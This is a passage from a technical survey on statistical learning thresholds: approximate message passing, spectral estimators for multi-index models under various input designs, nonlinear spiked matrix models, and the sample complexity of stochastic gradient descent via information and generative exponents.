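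In other models, a direction cannot be learned at any fixed sample ratio until another is known. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024) study the parity label $\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$ in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*. Reversing the signs of any two coordinates leaves this label unchanged, so it carries no information about first moments or about products such as $z_1z_2$. The label also does not depend on the sizes of the coordinates, so conditioning on it leaves every first and second moment unchanged, and the threshold is infinite.

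Now add a quadratic term:

$$y=z_1^2+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3).$$

AMP begins to learn $z_1$ at $\delta\approx0.575$, slightly above the phase retrieval threshold of $1/2$ because the unknown sign acts as noise. Once $z_1$ is known up to sign, we can subtract the quadratic term and divide out the sign of $z_1$. This leaves the sign of $z_2z_3$, possibly reversed in all samples at once. A parity of two coordinates changes a second moment, $\mathbb E[z_2z_3\mid y]$, and AMP learns both $z_2$ and $z_3$ when $\delta>\pi^2/4$. Simulations by Troiani and colleagues in only 500 dimensions closely matched both transitions.

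Functions that AMP can learn completely in this step-by-step way are called grand staircase functions. The sequence of steps can have any length. For instance, adding $\mathrm{sign}(z_3z_4z_5)$ to the label makes $z_4$ and $z_5$ learnable after $z_3$. A small network with label $\mathrm{sign}(z_1)+\mathrm{sign}(z_2)+\mathrm{sign}(z_3)$ behaves similarly. AMP learns the sum of the three signals at every sample ratio, but it separates them only when the ratio is above about 4.3. Physicists have studied this specialisation transition since the 1990s.

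Papers define "easy" and "hard" directions differently. Troiani and colleagues call a direction trivial if the first AMP iteration finds it, easy if it has a finite positive threshold, and hard if its threshold is infinite. Many of their easy directions are therefore hard in Montanari and Wang's sense, which we use here.

### The threshold of approximate message passing

Suppose that $\mathbb E[z\mid y]=0$ for every label, so that the first step of AMP learns nothing. The function $m(y)$ from the single-index model becomes a symmetric $k\times k$ matrix,

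$$G(y)=\mathbb E[zz^\top\mid y]-I .$$

Its diagonal entries record how much the inputs with label $y$ stretch along each signal, and its other entries record correlations between projections.

The overlap also becomes a $k\times k$ matrix, $M$. The calculation for a small overlap carries over from the single-index model. If AMP's current estimate predicts a small part $\sqrt M\,g$ of the projection vector, where $g$ is a standard normal vector, the label adds approximately $G(y)\sqrt M\,g$. The covariance of this term, averaged over labels, determines the next overlap:

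$$M_{t+1}\approx\delta\,\mathcal F(M_t),\qquad \mathcal F(M)=\mathbb E\big[G(y)\,M\,G(y)\big].$$

The map $\mathcal F$ is linear, so a small overlap grows if $\delta$ times its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. The threshold is

$$\frac1{\delta_{\text{alg}}}=\lambda_{\max}(\mathcal F).$$

An eigenvector of $\mathcal F$ is a matrix. Because $\mathcal F$ maps positive semidefinite matrices to positive semidefinite matrices, its largest eigenvalue has a positive semidefinite eigenvector, by a generalization of the Perron–Frobenius theorem. An overlap matrix must also be positive semidefinite. For $k=1$, $M$ is a number and $\mathcal F$ multiplies it by $\mathbb E[m(y)^2]$, so we recover the single-index formula.

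| Label | $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ |
|---|---|
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.594 |
| $z_1z_2z_3$ | 3.73 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4.91 |
| $\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2)$ | 2.47 |
| $\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$ | infinite |

For a product of two projections, both the sign and the size of the label affect the second moments. With three or more projections, only the size does, which helps explain the jump from 0.594 to 3.73.

As with one signal, state evolution started at zero overlap stays there. Troiani and colleagues therefore give AMP some side information, a very noisy copy of the signals:

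$$\sqrt\lambda\,W_0+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,Z .$$

Here $W_0$ is the signal matrix, scaled so that its entries have variance 1, and $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The strength $\lambda$ can be arbitrarily small but must not shrink as $d$ grows. Above $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, AMP takes on the order of $\log(1/\lambda)$ iterations to reach an overlap that does not depend on $\lambda$. Below $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, its overlap never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt\lambda$ for small $\lambda$, so AMP cannot amplify the initial hint.

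Nobody has such a hint in practice. In simulations, Troiani and colleagues found that AMP also succeeds from a random start, and they conjectured but did not prove that order $\log d$ iterations are enough in general. Chen, Shen and Xu's proof for random starts covers phase retrieval with a single signal. In February 2025, two groups proposed spectral methods that also avoid the need for a hint, using a matrix whose top eigenvector correlates with the signal as soon as $\delta$ exceeds $\delta_{\text{alg}}$.

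### Weighting inputs by a number

In *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli keep the weighted covariance matrix $D$, with a scalar weight $T(y_i)$ for each input, and use its top $k$ eigenvectors. The noise block is the same as for one signal, so the function $\psi$ that describes the bulk does not change. The function $\varphi$ becomes a $k\times k$ matrix,

$$\Phi(\lambda)=\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{T(y)\,zz^\top}{\lambda-T(y)}\Big],$$

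and $D$ has an outlier wherever one of its eigenvalues crosses $\psi$ to the right of the minimum $\bar\lambda$. There can be up to $k$ outliers, which appear at different sample ratios.

The lowest threshold that any scalar function $T$ can reach is given by

$$\frac1{\delta_{\text{scalar}}}=\max_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb E\big[(u^\top G(y)\,u)^2\big].$$

For a fixed $u$, this is the single-index formula for the projection $\langle u,z\rangle$, with all the other coordinates treated as noise in the channel. The best scalar method therefore has the same threshold as the single direction that is easiest to detect. Its preprocessing function also has the single-index form, $T(y)=1-1/\mathbb E[\langle u,z\rangle^2\mid y]$ with the maximizing $u$, up to a rescaling that depends on the sample ratio and keeps the weights bounded.

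One test of the method used a mixture of two phase retrieval problems in 1500 dimensions. Each label was the absolute value of the projection onto one of two signals, chosen with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the data did not include which signal was chosen. The signals had correlation 0.3. For these values the formula gives a threshold of about 1.09. The second eigenvector is more sensitive to the choice of $T$. With the $T$ that is best for ordinary phase retrieval, it had a positive overlap with the signals only above 19 samples per dimension. With the $T$ designed for the mixture, fewer than 7 were enough.

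How does the scalar threshold compare with AMP's? The largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ can be written as a maximum,

$$\lambda_{\max}(\mathcal F)=\max_{\|M\|_F=1}\mathbb E\,\operatorname{tr}\big[M\,G(y)\,M\,G(y)\big],$$

over symmetric matrices $M$. For $M=uu^\top$ the trace equals $(u^\top G(y)u)^2$. The scalar method thus maximizes the same quantity over matrices of rank one only. Its threshold can never be below AMP's, and the two agree if a matrix of rank one attains the maximum.

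This happens whenever the matrices $G(y)$ have the same eigenvectors $e_1,\dots,e_k$ for every label $y$. If $g_a(y)$ is the eigenvalue for $e_a$, then $\mathcal F$ multiplies $e_ae_b^\top$ by $\mathbb E[g_ag_b]$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the larger of $\mathbb E[g_a^2]$ and $\mathbb E[g_b^2]$. The largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is therefore $\max_a\mathbb E[g_a^2]$, and $e_ae_a^\top$ attains it for the maximizing $a$.

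The matrices $G(y)$ share eigenvectors in many cases, including every label that is symmetric in all its projections and the mixture, where they are all multiples of one fixed matrix. The first version of the paper made the link to AMP only for rank-one maximizers and checked it for $z_1z_2$. The published version added the general argument for shared eigenvectors.

### Weighting inputs by a matrix

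The label $y=z_1/z_2$ shows what can go wrong without shared eigenvectors. It determines the line through the origin on which the vector $z$ lies but says nothing about the length of $z$. Let $v$ be a unit vector along that line. The squared length of $z$ has mean 2, so

$$\mathbb E[zz^\top\mid y]=2vv^\top,\qquad G(y)=2vv^\top-I .$$

This $G(y)$ is a reflection whose eigenvectors change with the label. Since a reflection squares to the identity, $\mathcal F(I)=I$, so 1 is an eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$. Reflections preserve the norm of $M$, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1 and $\delta_{\text{alg}}=1$. For a scalar method, $u^\top G(y)u$ is the cosine of twice the angle between $u$ and $v$. Its mean square is $1/2$, so the best scalar threshold is 2.

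That is a poor result for this label, because the best scalar method begins to work only when there are already enough samples to find both signals by solving linear equations. Each noiseless sample gives the linear equation $\langle w_1,x_i\rangle=y_i\langle w_2,x_i\rangle$, and $2d-1$ such equations determine $w_1$ and $w_2$ up to a common factor.

Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, replace the scalar weight by a symmetric $k\times k$ matrix $T(y)$. The spectral matrix then has $kd$ rows and consists of $k^2$ blocks of size $d\times d$:

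$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nT(y_i)\otimes x_ix_i^\top .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that block $(a,b)$ weights the samples by the entry $T_{ab}(y_i)$. We can rearrange an eigenvector of length $kd$ into a $d\times k$ matrix $V$, whose columns serve as estimates. The top eigenvector maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(V^\top x_i)^\top\,T(y_i)\,(V^\top x_i)$$

among all $V$ of a given length. The vector $V^\top x_i$ is the candidate's guess for $z_i$. A matrix weight can favour guesses that point along $v$ and penalize those perpendicular to it, with a different $v$ for each sample. A scalar weight has no way to do this, because it treats all the coordinates of the guess alike.

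The weights come from linearizing AMP near zero overlap, as in the single-index model, and the result has the same form:

$$T^*(y)=I-\mathbb E[zz^\top\mid y]^{-1}.$$

For $k=1$, this is the function that maximizes the overlap. Defilippis and colleagues construct a second, asymmetric matrix from the same linearization. For $k=1$, the two matrices reduce to those that Maillard and colleagues had compared for phase retrieval.

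State evolution predicted that the new method would begin to work exactly at $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, but this had been proved for the spectrum only when the matrices $G(y)$ share eigenvectors. In that case we can rotate the signals so that every $T^*(y)$ is diagonal. The off-diagonal blocks of $D$ then vanish, and each of the $k$ diagonal blocks is a weighted covariance matrix with scalar weights, so the single-index theory applies to each one. For labels such as $z_1/z_2$, no rotation makes all the weights diagonal, so the blocks stay coupled. They are also strongly dependent because they all use the same inputs. Defilippis and colleagues conjectured that the threshold was still $\delta_{\text{alg}}$. A year later, in February 2026, Montanari and Wang listed finding a spectral algorithm that matches $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ for $k>1$ as an open problem.

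### A proof for all matrix weights

Krzakala and colleagues proved the conjecture in August 2026. Their theorem covers bounded symmetric weights $T(y)$ of any fixed size $r\times r$, where $r$ need not equal the number of signals.

The derivation follows the same route as for one signal. Separate each input into its $k$ signal coordinates and the rest, and eliminate the rest. The number $g$ that summarized the noise becomes an $r\times r$ matrix $\Gamma$, which solves a matrix version of the earlier noise equation:

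$$\ell I-\mathbb E\big[T(I-\Gamma T)^{-1}\big]=\frac1\delta\,\Gamma^{-1}.$$

Here $\ell$ is again a position on the eigenvalue axis. For $r=1$, multiplying by $g$ recovers the scalar equation. The solution determines the limiting eigenvalue density and hence the upper edge of the bulk.

An outlier appears at the position $\ell$ above the edge where

$$\ell=\lambda_{\max}\Big(\mathbb E\big[T(I-\Gamma T)^{-1}\otimes\mathbb E[zz^\top\mid y]\big]\Big).$$

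The matrix on the right has only $rk$ rows, so a problem about a huge random matrix reduces to one about a matrix of fixed size. The right-hand side minus $\ell$ decreases strictly as $\ell$ grows, so there is at most one solution. If one exists, the largest eigenvalue separates from the bulk and its eigenvector achieves weak recovery. Otherwise the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk.

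Much of the difficulty comes from the noise. A few noise eigenvalues could lie above the edge without changing the limiting density, and one might mistake them for signal. To rule them out, Krzakala and colleagues compare the noise block with an operator from free probability whose upper edge they can bound.

Optimizing over the weights gives a function $T^*$ that produces an outlier for every $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$. No bounded weights of any fixed size produce one below $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, so using weights larger than $k\times k$ does not help. For other choices of $T$, the theorem does not settle whether an outlier, once it appears, persists as samples are added. Lu and Li's channel with three thresholds shows that it can disappear, even for one signal.

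The optimality result requires the eigenvalues of $\mathbb E[zz^\top\mid y]$ to stay above a positive constant, which keeps $T^*$ bounded. The noiseless label $z_1/z_2$ fails this condition because its conditional second moment, $2vv^\top$, has a zero eigenvalue. Replacing a random fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels with labels from unrelated inputs makes the condition hold. This multiplies $G(y)$ by $1-\epsilon$, so the matrix threshold is $1/(1-\epsilon)^2$ and the scalar threshold is twice that. With 5% of the labels replaced, the thresholds are 1.11 and 2.22.

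Recovery here is meant in the weaker of the two senses. When the strongest second-moment information lies in only part of the signal subspace, $T^*$ is restricted to that part. For $z_1^2+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$, the weight is a single number and the eigenvector estimates only $w_1$. Finding $w_2$ and $w_3$ takes a further step that uses the estimate of $w_1$.

### What remains unproved below the threshold

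The lower bound applies to estimators that take the top eigenvector of a matrix of the form $\frac1n\sum_iT(y_i)\otimes x_ix_i^\top$. Because AMP is also optimal among first-order methods with a fixed number of iterations, $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ is a barrier for two large classes of algorithm. No theorem rules out a different polynomial-time algorithm that works with fewer samples. Troiani and colleagues also stress that $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ may or may not coincide with the information-theoretic threshold.

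For wide networks, the distance between the two kinds of limit can be very large. In their 2026 work on noise sensitivity, Defilippis and colleagues also study labels that add up $k$ neurons,

$$y=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{a=1}^k\sigma(z_a)+\text{noise},$$

where they let $k$ grow after $d$ has gone to infinity. They ask when an algorithm can tell the individual neurons apart. With unlimited computing time, the required sample ratio grows in proportion to $k$. For even $\sigma$, AMP needs a ratio of order $k^{\beta_*}$, where $\beta_*$ is the noise sensitivity exponent.

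The exponent is the same as for a single neuron in heavy noise because the other neurons act as noise. Each neuron contributes about $1/k$ of the label's variance, and the sum of the others is nearly Gaussian. The effective signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda$ is therefore about $1/k$, so the single-index threshold $\lambda^{-\beta_*}$ becomes $k^{\beta_*}$. For the quartic function with $\beta_*=2$, doubling the number of neurons doubles the sample ratio that an exhaustive search needs but quadruples the ratio for AMP. A fast algorithm that worked between these two scales would contradict the conjecture that $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ limits all efficient methods, but not any result proved so far.

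## Does the transition survive other data and other nonlinear channels?

The thresholds so far assume inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates, but diffraction measurements come from a Fourier transform, and genetic data have strongly correlated coordinates. A transition still occurs in these settings, but at a different sample ratio. Orthogonal inputs raise the threshold, while correlations lower it.

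### Orthogonal inputs

Suppose the inputs cover all directions so evenly that the sample covariance matrix $S$ is exactly the identity. The $n\times d$ data matrix then has perpendicular columns of equal length, which requires $n\ge d$. The signal is harder to find in this case, even though $S$ no longer has a spread-out noise spectrum.

The case $n=d$ shows why. The inputs are then perpendicular to one another, and each is an eigenvector of $D$ with eigenvalue $T(y_i)$. The top eigenvector is therefore the input with the largest weight, which is almost perpendicular to the signal. *Spectral Initialization for High-Dimensional Phase Retrieval with Biased Spatial Directions* (2024) proves that the spectral method is ineffective for any set of at most $d$ perpendicular inputs. In phase retrieval no other method can do better, because the labels give only the absolute values of the signal's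 coordinates along the inputs, not their signs.

For complex phase retrieval with $n>d$ and random orthonormal columns, *Spectral Method for Phase Retrieval* (Ma, Dudeja and colleagues, 2019) calculated a threshold of 2, compared with 1 for Gaussian inputs. The derivation was partly heuristic, but *Analysis of Spectral Methods for Phase Retrieval with Random Orthogonal Matrices* (Dudeja, Bakhshizadeh and colleagues, 2019) proved the underlying formulas using free probability.

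We can get the threshold from these formulas by a change of variable. Let $\bar\lambda$ again be the parameter value at the edge of the bulk, and define

$$V=\frac{G}{\mathbb E[G]}-1,\qquad G=\frac1{\bar\lambda-T(y)} .$$

An outlier then exists when

$$\mathbb E[V^2]=\frac1{\delta-1},\qquad \mathbb E[V\,m]>\frac1{\delta-1} .$$

These are the two conditions for Gaussian inputs with $\delta-1$ in place of $\delta$. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument still applies, and the optimal threshold becomes $1+\delta_{\text{alg}}$. Orthogonality therefore requires exactly one extra sample per dimension for every channel. The threshold rises from 1 to 2 for complex phase retrieval, from 0.5 to 1.5 for real phase retrieval, and from 0.925 to 1.925 for the one-bit label.

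Ma and colleagues find that the preprocessing function $T^*(y)=1-1/\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$, with $|z|^2$ replacing $z^2$ for complex data, still gives the largest overlap at every sample ratio. For complex phase retrieval, they also give a bounded function, $1-1/(y+\delta-2)$, that reaches the threshold. Its squared overlap is $(\delta^2-2\delta)/(\delta^2-2)$, which is 0.43 at $\delta=3$.

The formulas were also accurate in their simulations of coded diffraction patterns, where random masks make the columns orthogonal. Orthogonality probably explains why the Gaussian formulas failed at two measurements per pixel in Mondelli and Montanari's photograph experiment, since 2 is exactly the threshold for orthogonal columns.

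For real phase retrieval without noise, orthogonality also creates a range of sample sizes, absent with Gaussian inputs, where the labels determine the signal up to its sign but AMP has no overlap with it. Maillard and colleagues find that the labels suffice from one sample per dimension, while a version of AMP designed for such matrices has no overlap below 1.5 and needs 1.584 for perfect recovery. In the complex case, the best possible estimator goes from no overlap to perfect recovery at $\delta=2$, while AMP reaches perfect recovery only at about 2.265.

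### Correlated inputs

Maillard and colleagues give a threshold for any data matrix whose distribution stays the same when we rotate all the inputs together. Let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of $S$ chosen at random, with the data scaled so that $\mathbb E[\lambda]=1$. The threshold is the solution of

$$\delta\,\mathbb E[\lambda^2]=1+\delta_{\text{alg}} .$$

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues have variance $1/\delta$, so the left-hand side is $\delta+1$ and the threshold is $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, as expected. The threshold falls as the eigenvalues become more spread out, so it is highest for orthogonal columns, where $\mathbb E[\lambda^2]$ takes its smallest possible value, 1.

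Correlated Gaussian inputs fit the same pattern. *Spectral Estimators for Structured Generalized Linear Models via Approximate Message Passing* treats inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a signal that has no preferred alignment with its eigenvectors. If we rescale the inputs so that the projection still has variance 1, the optimal threshold is

$$\delta_\Sigma=\delta_{\text{alg}}\;\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{d\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} .$$

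The ratio $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ acts as an effective number of dimensions. If half the coordinates have almost no variance and the rest have equal variance, this number is $d/2$ and the threshold for weak recovery halves. But the labels then contain almost no information about half of the signal, so even past this lower threshold, the overlap cannot rise much above 0.71 without a great deal of data.

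For real noiseless phase retrieval, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Inputs | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Random orthogonal columns | 1.5 |
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0.5 |
| Gaussian, each coordinate has correlation 0.1 with 34 others | 0.37 |
| Rows of a product of two Gaussian matrices, the second one square | 0.25 |
| Gaussian, coordinates $i$ and $j$ have correlation $0.9^{\lvert i-j\rvert}$ | 0.052 |

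In simulations with 2000 dimensions, each of the three Gaussian designs in the table gave the largest overlap in some range of sample ratios.

In the simulations, using a known $\Sigma$ to remove the correlations, by multiplying each input by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, made the overlap significantly worse over a wide range of sample ratios. The threshold formula explains part of the loss, because whitened inputs are isotropic and the threshold therefore goes back up to 0.5.

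The optimal preprocessing function depends on $\Sigma$ only through its trace, which can be estimated from a small sample. Estimating the whole matrix can take more data than the spectral method itself. The proof that no other function has a lower threshold requires the counterpart of the curve $\varphi$ to be decreasing. The paper proves this for nonnegative $T$ and gives numerical evidence for other $T$.

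### Where universality ends

A result is universal if it depends on only a few features of the data, not their exact distribution. Maillard and colleagues tested for universality with Hadamard matrices, which have orthogonal columns and entries of $1$ and $-1$. Randomly subsampled Hadamard matrices with 8192 rows gave the same errors as random orthogonal matrices, despite containing far less randomness. Maillard and colleagues conjecture that $T^*$ is optimal for every rotation-invariant design, and the theorem on correlated Gaussian inputs proves this for one class of spectra.

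The advantage of $T^*$ also extends to some real data. *Spectral Estimators for Structured Generalized Linear Models via Approximate Message Passing* uses filtered and normalized gene-expression measurements from skin and muscle as inputs, with randomly generated signals. The optimal function $T^*$ does much better than the older truncation rules, even when their cutoffs are tuned separately at each sample ratio.

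The predictions fail, for example, when a few directions have much larger variance than the rest. $\Sigma$ then has outliers of its own, which produce outliers in $D$ that are unrelated to the labels. An analyst could easily mistake one for the signal. The theorem excludes such covariance matrices.

Recovery can also fail when the signal is concentrated on a few coordinates. Suppose the inputs are vectors of random signs. If the signal is spread over many coordinates, the projection $z$ is a sum of many small terms and is nearly Gaussian, so the label $z^2$ is informative. But if the signal is a coordinate axis, $z^2=1$ for every sample and the labels contain no information.

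Ma and colleagues point out that Fourier measurements without random masks are still an open case. Such measurements matter in practice because masks for X-ray crystallography would need features smaller than a nanometre.

### Nonlinear functions of a noisy matrix

In a single-index model, the nonlinearity acts on one number per sample. It can also act on every entry of a matrix. Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*, study the symmetric $N\times N$ matrix

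$$Y_{ij}=\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big[f\Big(Z_{ij}+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt N}\,x_ix_j\Big)-\mathbb E f(Z)\Big],$$

where the $Z_{ij}$ are independent noise variables and the signal $x$ has independent random entries. We take both to have mean 0 and variance 1. For $f(u)=u$ this is the spiked Wigner model, with its transition at $\gamma=1$.

The signal shifts each entry only slightly, so we can expand $f$ in the shift. Averaging over the noise leaves

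$$\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{\vartheta_k}{k!}\Big(\frac{\gamma\,x_ix_j}{\sqrt N}\Big)^k,\qquad \vartheta_k=\mathbb E\big[f^{(k)}(Z)\big].$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix built from $x^k$, the vector with entries $x_i^k$. Every further factor of the shift makes a term smaller, so the first nonzero coefficient determines the outcome. Let $k$ be its index. Guionnet and colleagues prove that, up to an error that vanishes as $N$ grows,

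$$Y\approx\sigma W+\beta\,uu^\top,\qquad u=\frac{x^k}{\|x^k\|},\qquad \beta=\frac{\gamma^k}{N^{(k-1)/2}}\,\frac{\vartheta_k\,\mathbb E[x_1^{2k}]}{k!},$$

where $W$ is a noise matrix with a semicircle spectrum from $-2$ to 2 and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $f(Z)$. This is a linear spiked model with its own BBP transition at $|\beta|=\sigma$. Above it, the outlier is at $\beta+\sigma^2/\beta$ and the squared overlap with $u$ is $1-\sigma^2/\beta^2$. For $\beta$ to reach a constant size, $\gamma$ must grow like $N^{\frac12(1-1/k)}$.

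Take $f(u)=|u|$ with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian signal. The first coefficient is the mean of $\mathrm{sign}(Z)$, which is zero. The second is $\mathbb E[|Z|(Z^2-1)]=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, which we get from integration by parts without differentiating $|u|$ twice. So $k=2$ and we write $\gamma=\gamma_0N^{1/4}$. With $\mathbb E[x_1^4]=3$ and $\sigma^2=1-2/\pi$, we get $\beta=1.20\,\gamma_0^2$ and $\sigma=0.60$. The transition is at $\gamma_0=0.71$, or $\gamma=7.1$ for $N=10{,}000$. It would be at $\gamma=1$ if we observed the matrix without the absolute value. At $\gamma_0=1$, the bulk ends at 1.21, the outlier is at 1.50 and the squared overlap is 0.75.

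This overlap is with $x^2$, not $x$, so the signs of the entries are lost. It also overstates how much we have learned, because all entries of $x^2$ are positive and a vector of ones already has squared overlap $1/3$ with it. If the signal consists of random signs, $x^2$ is the vector of ones, and the eigenvector gives no information about the signal.

The function $u^3-3u$ has $k=3$, so the transition requires $\gamma$ of order $N^{1/3}$. For a Gaussian signal, the threshold is $0.55\,N^{1/3}$, or about 12 for $N=10{,}000$. But the function retains information about the sign of $u$, so a better choice of weights avoids this growth with $N$, as it does for the label $z^3-3z$. If we replace every observed value above 2 by $1$, every value below $-2$ by $-1$ and the others by 0, the combined function has a nonzero first coefficient, and the transition occurs at $\gamma\approx2$ for every large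 $N$. No such replacement helps with the absolute value, because any function of $|u|$ is even.

In simulations by Guionnet and colleagues, the required signal strength grew with exponents of about 0.25 and 0.33 for the two functions, as predicted. The approximation error shrinks slowly, roughly like $N^{-1/(2k)}$ for smooth functions, so a larger $k$ requires larger matrices for the theory to be accurate.

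Baik and Silverstein found that the linear BBP transition does not depend on the exact distribution of the noise. The nonlinear transition does, because the coefficients $\vartheta_k$ are averages over the noise. For $u^3-3u$, the first coefficient is $3(\mathbb E[Z^2]-1)$. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 1.1 makes it 0.3, and the necessary $\gamma$ no longer grows with $N$. The signal must also be spread over many entries. If one entry holds all of it, the shift there is too large for the expansion to hold, and a constant $\gamma$ is enough when the nonlinearity is the absolute value.

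### When the overlap jumps

For the weighted covariance matrices considered so far, the overlap grows continuously from zero because the curves $\varphi$ and $\psi$ first cross at the minimum of $\psi$. But $\lambda$ must stay above the largest weight, and if weights near that maximum are very rare, $\psi$ can still have a positive slope when $\lambda$ comes down to it. The overlap then starts at a positive value.

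This can happen in ordinary phase retrieval. Take the function

$$T(y)=\frac{y-1}{y+s-1},$$

which is Mondelli and Montanari's choice when $s=\sqrt{2\delta}$. Now fix $s=\sqrt2$, the value for $\delta=1$, and vary the sample ratio. The weights approach 1 only for very large labels, so $\lambda$ can go down to 1. There $\varphi=\sqrt2$ and $\psi=1/\delta$, so an outlier appears at $\delta=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. At this point $\psi'=0.41$ and $\varphi'=-5$, and the squared overlap, $\psi'/(\psi'-\varphi')$, jumps from 0 to 0.077.

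The jump comes from the weights rather than a sudden gain in information, since the best preprocessing function already achieves a squared overlap of 0.091 at this sample ratio. For general $s>1$, the threshold is $s/2$ and the overlap jumps. As $s$ decreases to 1, the threshold falls to its optimal value of $1/2$ and the jump disappears.

Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, find the same pattern in matrices whose weights also depend on the output of a small, randomly initialized network. When a network with two hidden units has to learn one hidden direction, the transition can be continuous or discontinuous, depending on a constant in the loss function. The threshold is lowest at the value of this constant where the transition changes from one kind to the other. In the discontinuous case, the density of eigenvalues near the edge falls off like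 $e^{-A/s}$, where $s$ is the distance from the edge and $A>0$ is a constant.

Such a thin edge is hard to see in simulations. In the phase retrieval example, the largest of 10,000 labels is typically about 15, which gives a weight of 0.91 instead of the limiting maximum of 1. The noise eigenvalues therefore end below their theoretical edge, and an outlier can appear too early. Annesi and colleagues also report that recovery is possible with finite-size matrices well before the predicted jump.

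## How does the sample size that stochastic gradient descent needs grow with dimension?

For most labels, a spectral method or AMP works once the number of samples per dimension exceeds a constant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, may need a total number of samples that grows like $d\log d$, $d^2$ or a higher power of $d$. In high dimension, a difference between powers of $d$ outweighs any constant factor, so we compare growth rates first.

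In one-pass SGD, each step uses a new sample, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. Ben Arous and colleagues analyze this algorithm for a single neuron that computes $\sigma(\langle v,x\rangle)$ with a unit weight vector $v$. The labels $y$ are $\sigma(z)$ plus noise. Each step moves $v$ slightly to reduce the squared error on the current sample, then rescales it to length one.

### The information exponent

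The expected loss depends on $v$ only through its inner product with the signal, $r=\langle v,w\rangle$. To see how, expand $\sigma$ in the normalized Hermite polynomials $h_j$, with coefficients $u_j=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)h_j(z)]$. The average of $h_j(\langle v,x\rangle)\,h_k(\langle w,x\rangle)$ is $r^j$ if $j=k$ and zero otherwise, so

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\sigma(\langle v,x\rangle))^2\big]=2\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-r^j)+\text{noise variance}.$$

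The information exponent $p$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $u_j\neq0$. At a random start, $r$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the term with $j=p$ dominates and the slope of the loss is proportional to $r^{p-1}$. For $p=1$ the slope does not depend on $r$, but for larger $p$ the loss is almost flat where training begins.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD needs on the order of $d$ samples for $p=1$, $d\log d$ for $p=2$ and $d^{p-1}$ for $p\ge3$, up to logarithmic factors. A short calculation explains these rates. With step size $\eta/d$, the inner product changes in each step by about

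$$r_{t+1}-r_t\approx\frac{\eta}{d}\,\big(c\,r_t^{\,p-1}+\xi_t\big),$$

where $c>0$ is a constant and $\xi_t$ is random noise of constant size. Without the noise, growing from $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant would take about $d/\eta$ steps for $p=1$, $(d\log d)/\eta$ for $p=2$ and $d^{p/2}/\eta$ for $p\ge3$.

Over $n$ steps, the noise adds up to about $\eta\sqrt n/d$. To keep this below the initial value $1/\sqrt d$, we need $\eta\le\sqrt{d/n}$. A smaller step size slows the drift, however. For $p\ge3$, the number of steps must now satisfy

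$$n\ge\frac{d^{p/2}}{\eta}\ge d^{p/2}\sqrt{\frac nd},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge d^{p-1}.$$

For $p=2$, the same argument gives $d\log^2d$, which is also the theorem's sufficient condition, while the proven lower bound is $d\log d$. For $p\ge3$, the lower bound of order $d^{p-1}$ assumes a step size within the noise limit. For $\eta$ of constant size, Ben Arous and colleagues' argument rules out only sample sizes up to about $d^{p/2}$.

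A small change to the label can therefore greatly increase the number of samples needed. The function $z^3$ has information exponent 1, while $z^3-3z$ is a multiple of $h_3$ and has exponent 3. In simulations with 3000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 100 samples per dimension for the label $z^2$, which has exponent 2, and 30,000 for $z^3-3z$. When training started at an overlap of 0.5, 500 samples per dimension were enough for both.

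The loss formula assumes that the neuron's activation matches the label function. If the neuron has a different activation, with coefficients $v_j$, the products $u_jv_j$ replace the squares $u_j^2$ and can be negative. If the first nonzero product is negative and belongs to $j=2$, then $r=0$ is a local minimum and SGD does not leave it in polynomial time. If the loss is $-r^2+r^4$ plus a constant, SGD escapes from zero but stops at $r=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

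### The generative exponent

The information exponent describes what the raw label $y$ reveals, but we can transform the labels before training. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent $p_*$ as the smallest information exponent that any transformation $T(y)$ can achieve. Equivalently, it is the smallest $j\ge1$ for which $\mathbb E[h_j(z)\mid y]$ is not always zero. The first two of these conditional moments are familiar:

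$$\mathbb E[h_1(z)\mid y]=\mathbb E[z\mid y],\qquad \mathbb E[h_2(z)\mid y]=\frac{m(y)}{\sqrt2}.$$

A sample size linear in $d$ is enough when the exponent $p_*$ is at most 2. If $p_*=1$, a weighted average of the inputs weakly recovers the signal at every sample ratio. If $p_*=2$, the average fails, but $\mathbb E[m(y)^2]$ is positive, so $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ is finite and a spectral method needs order $d$ samples.

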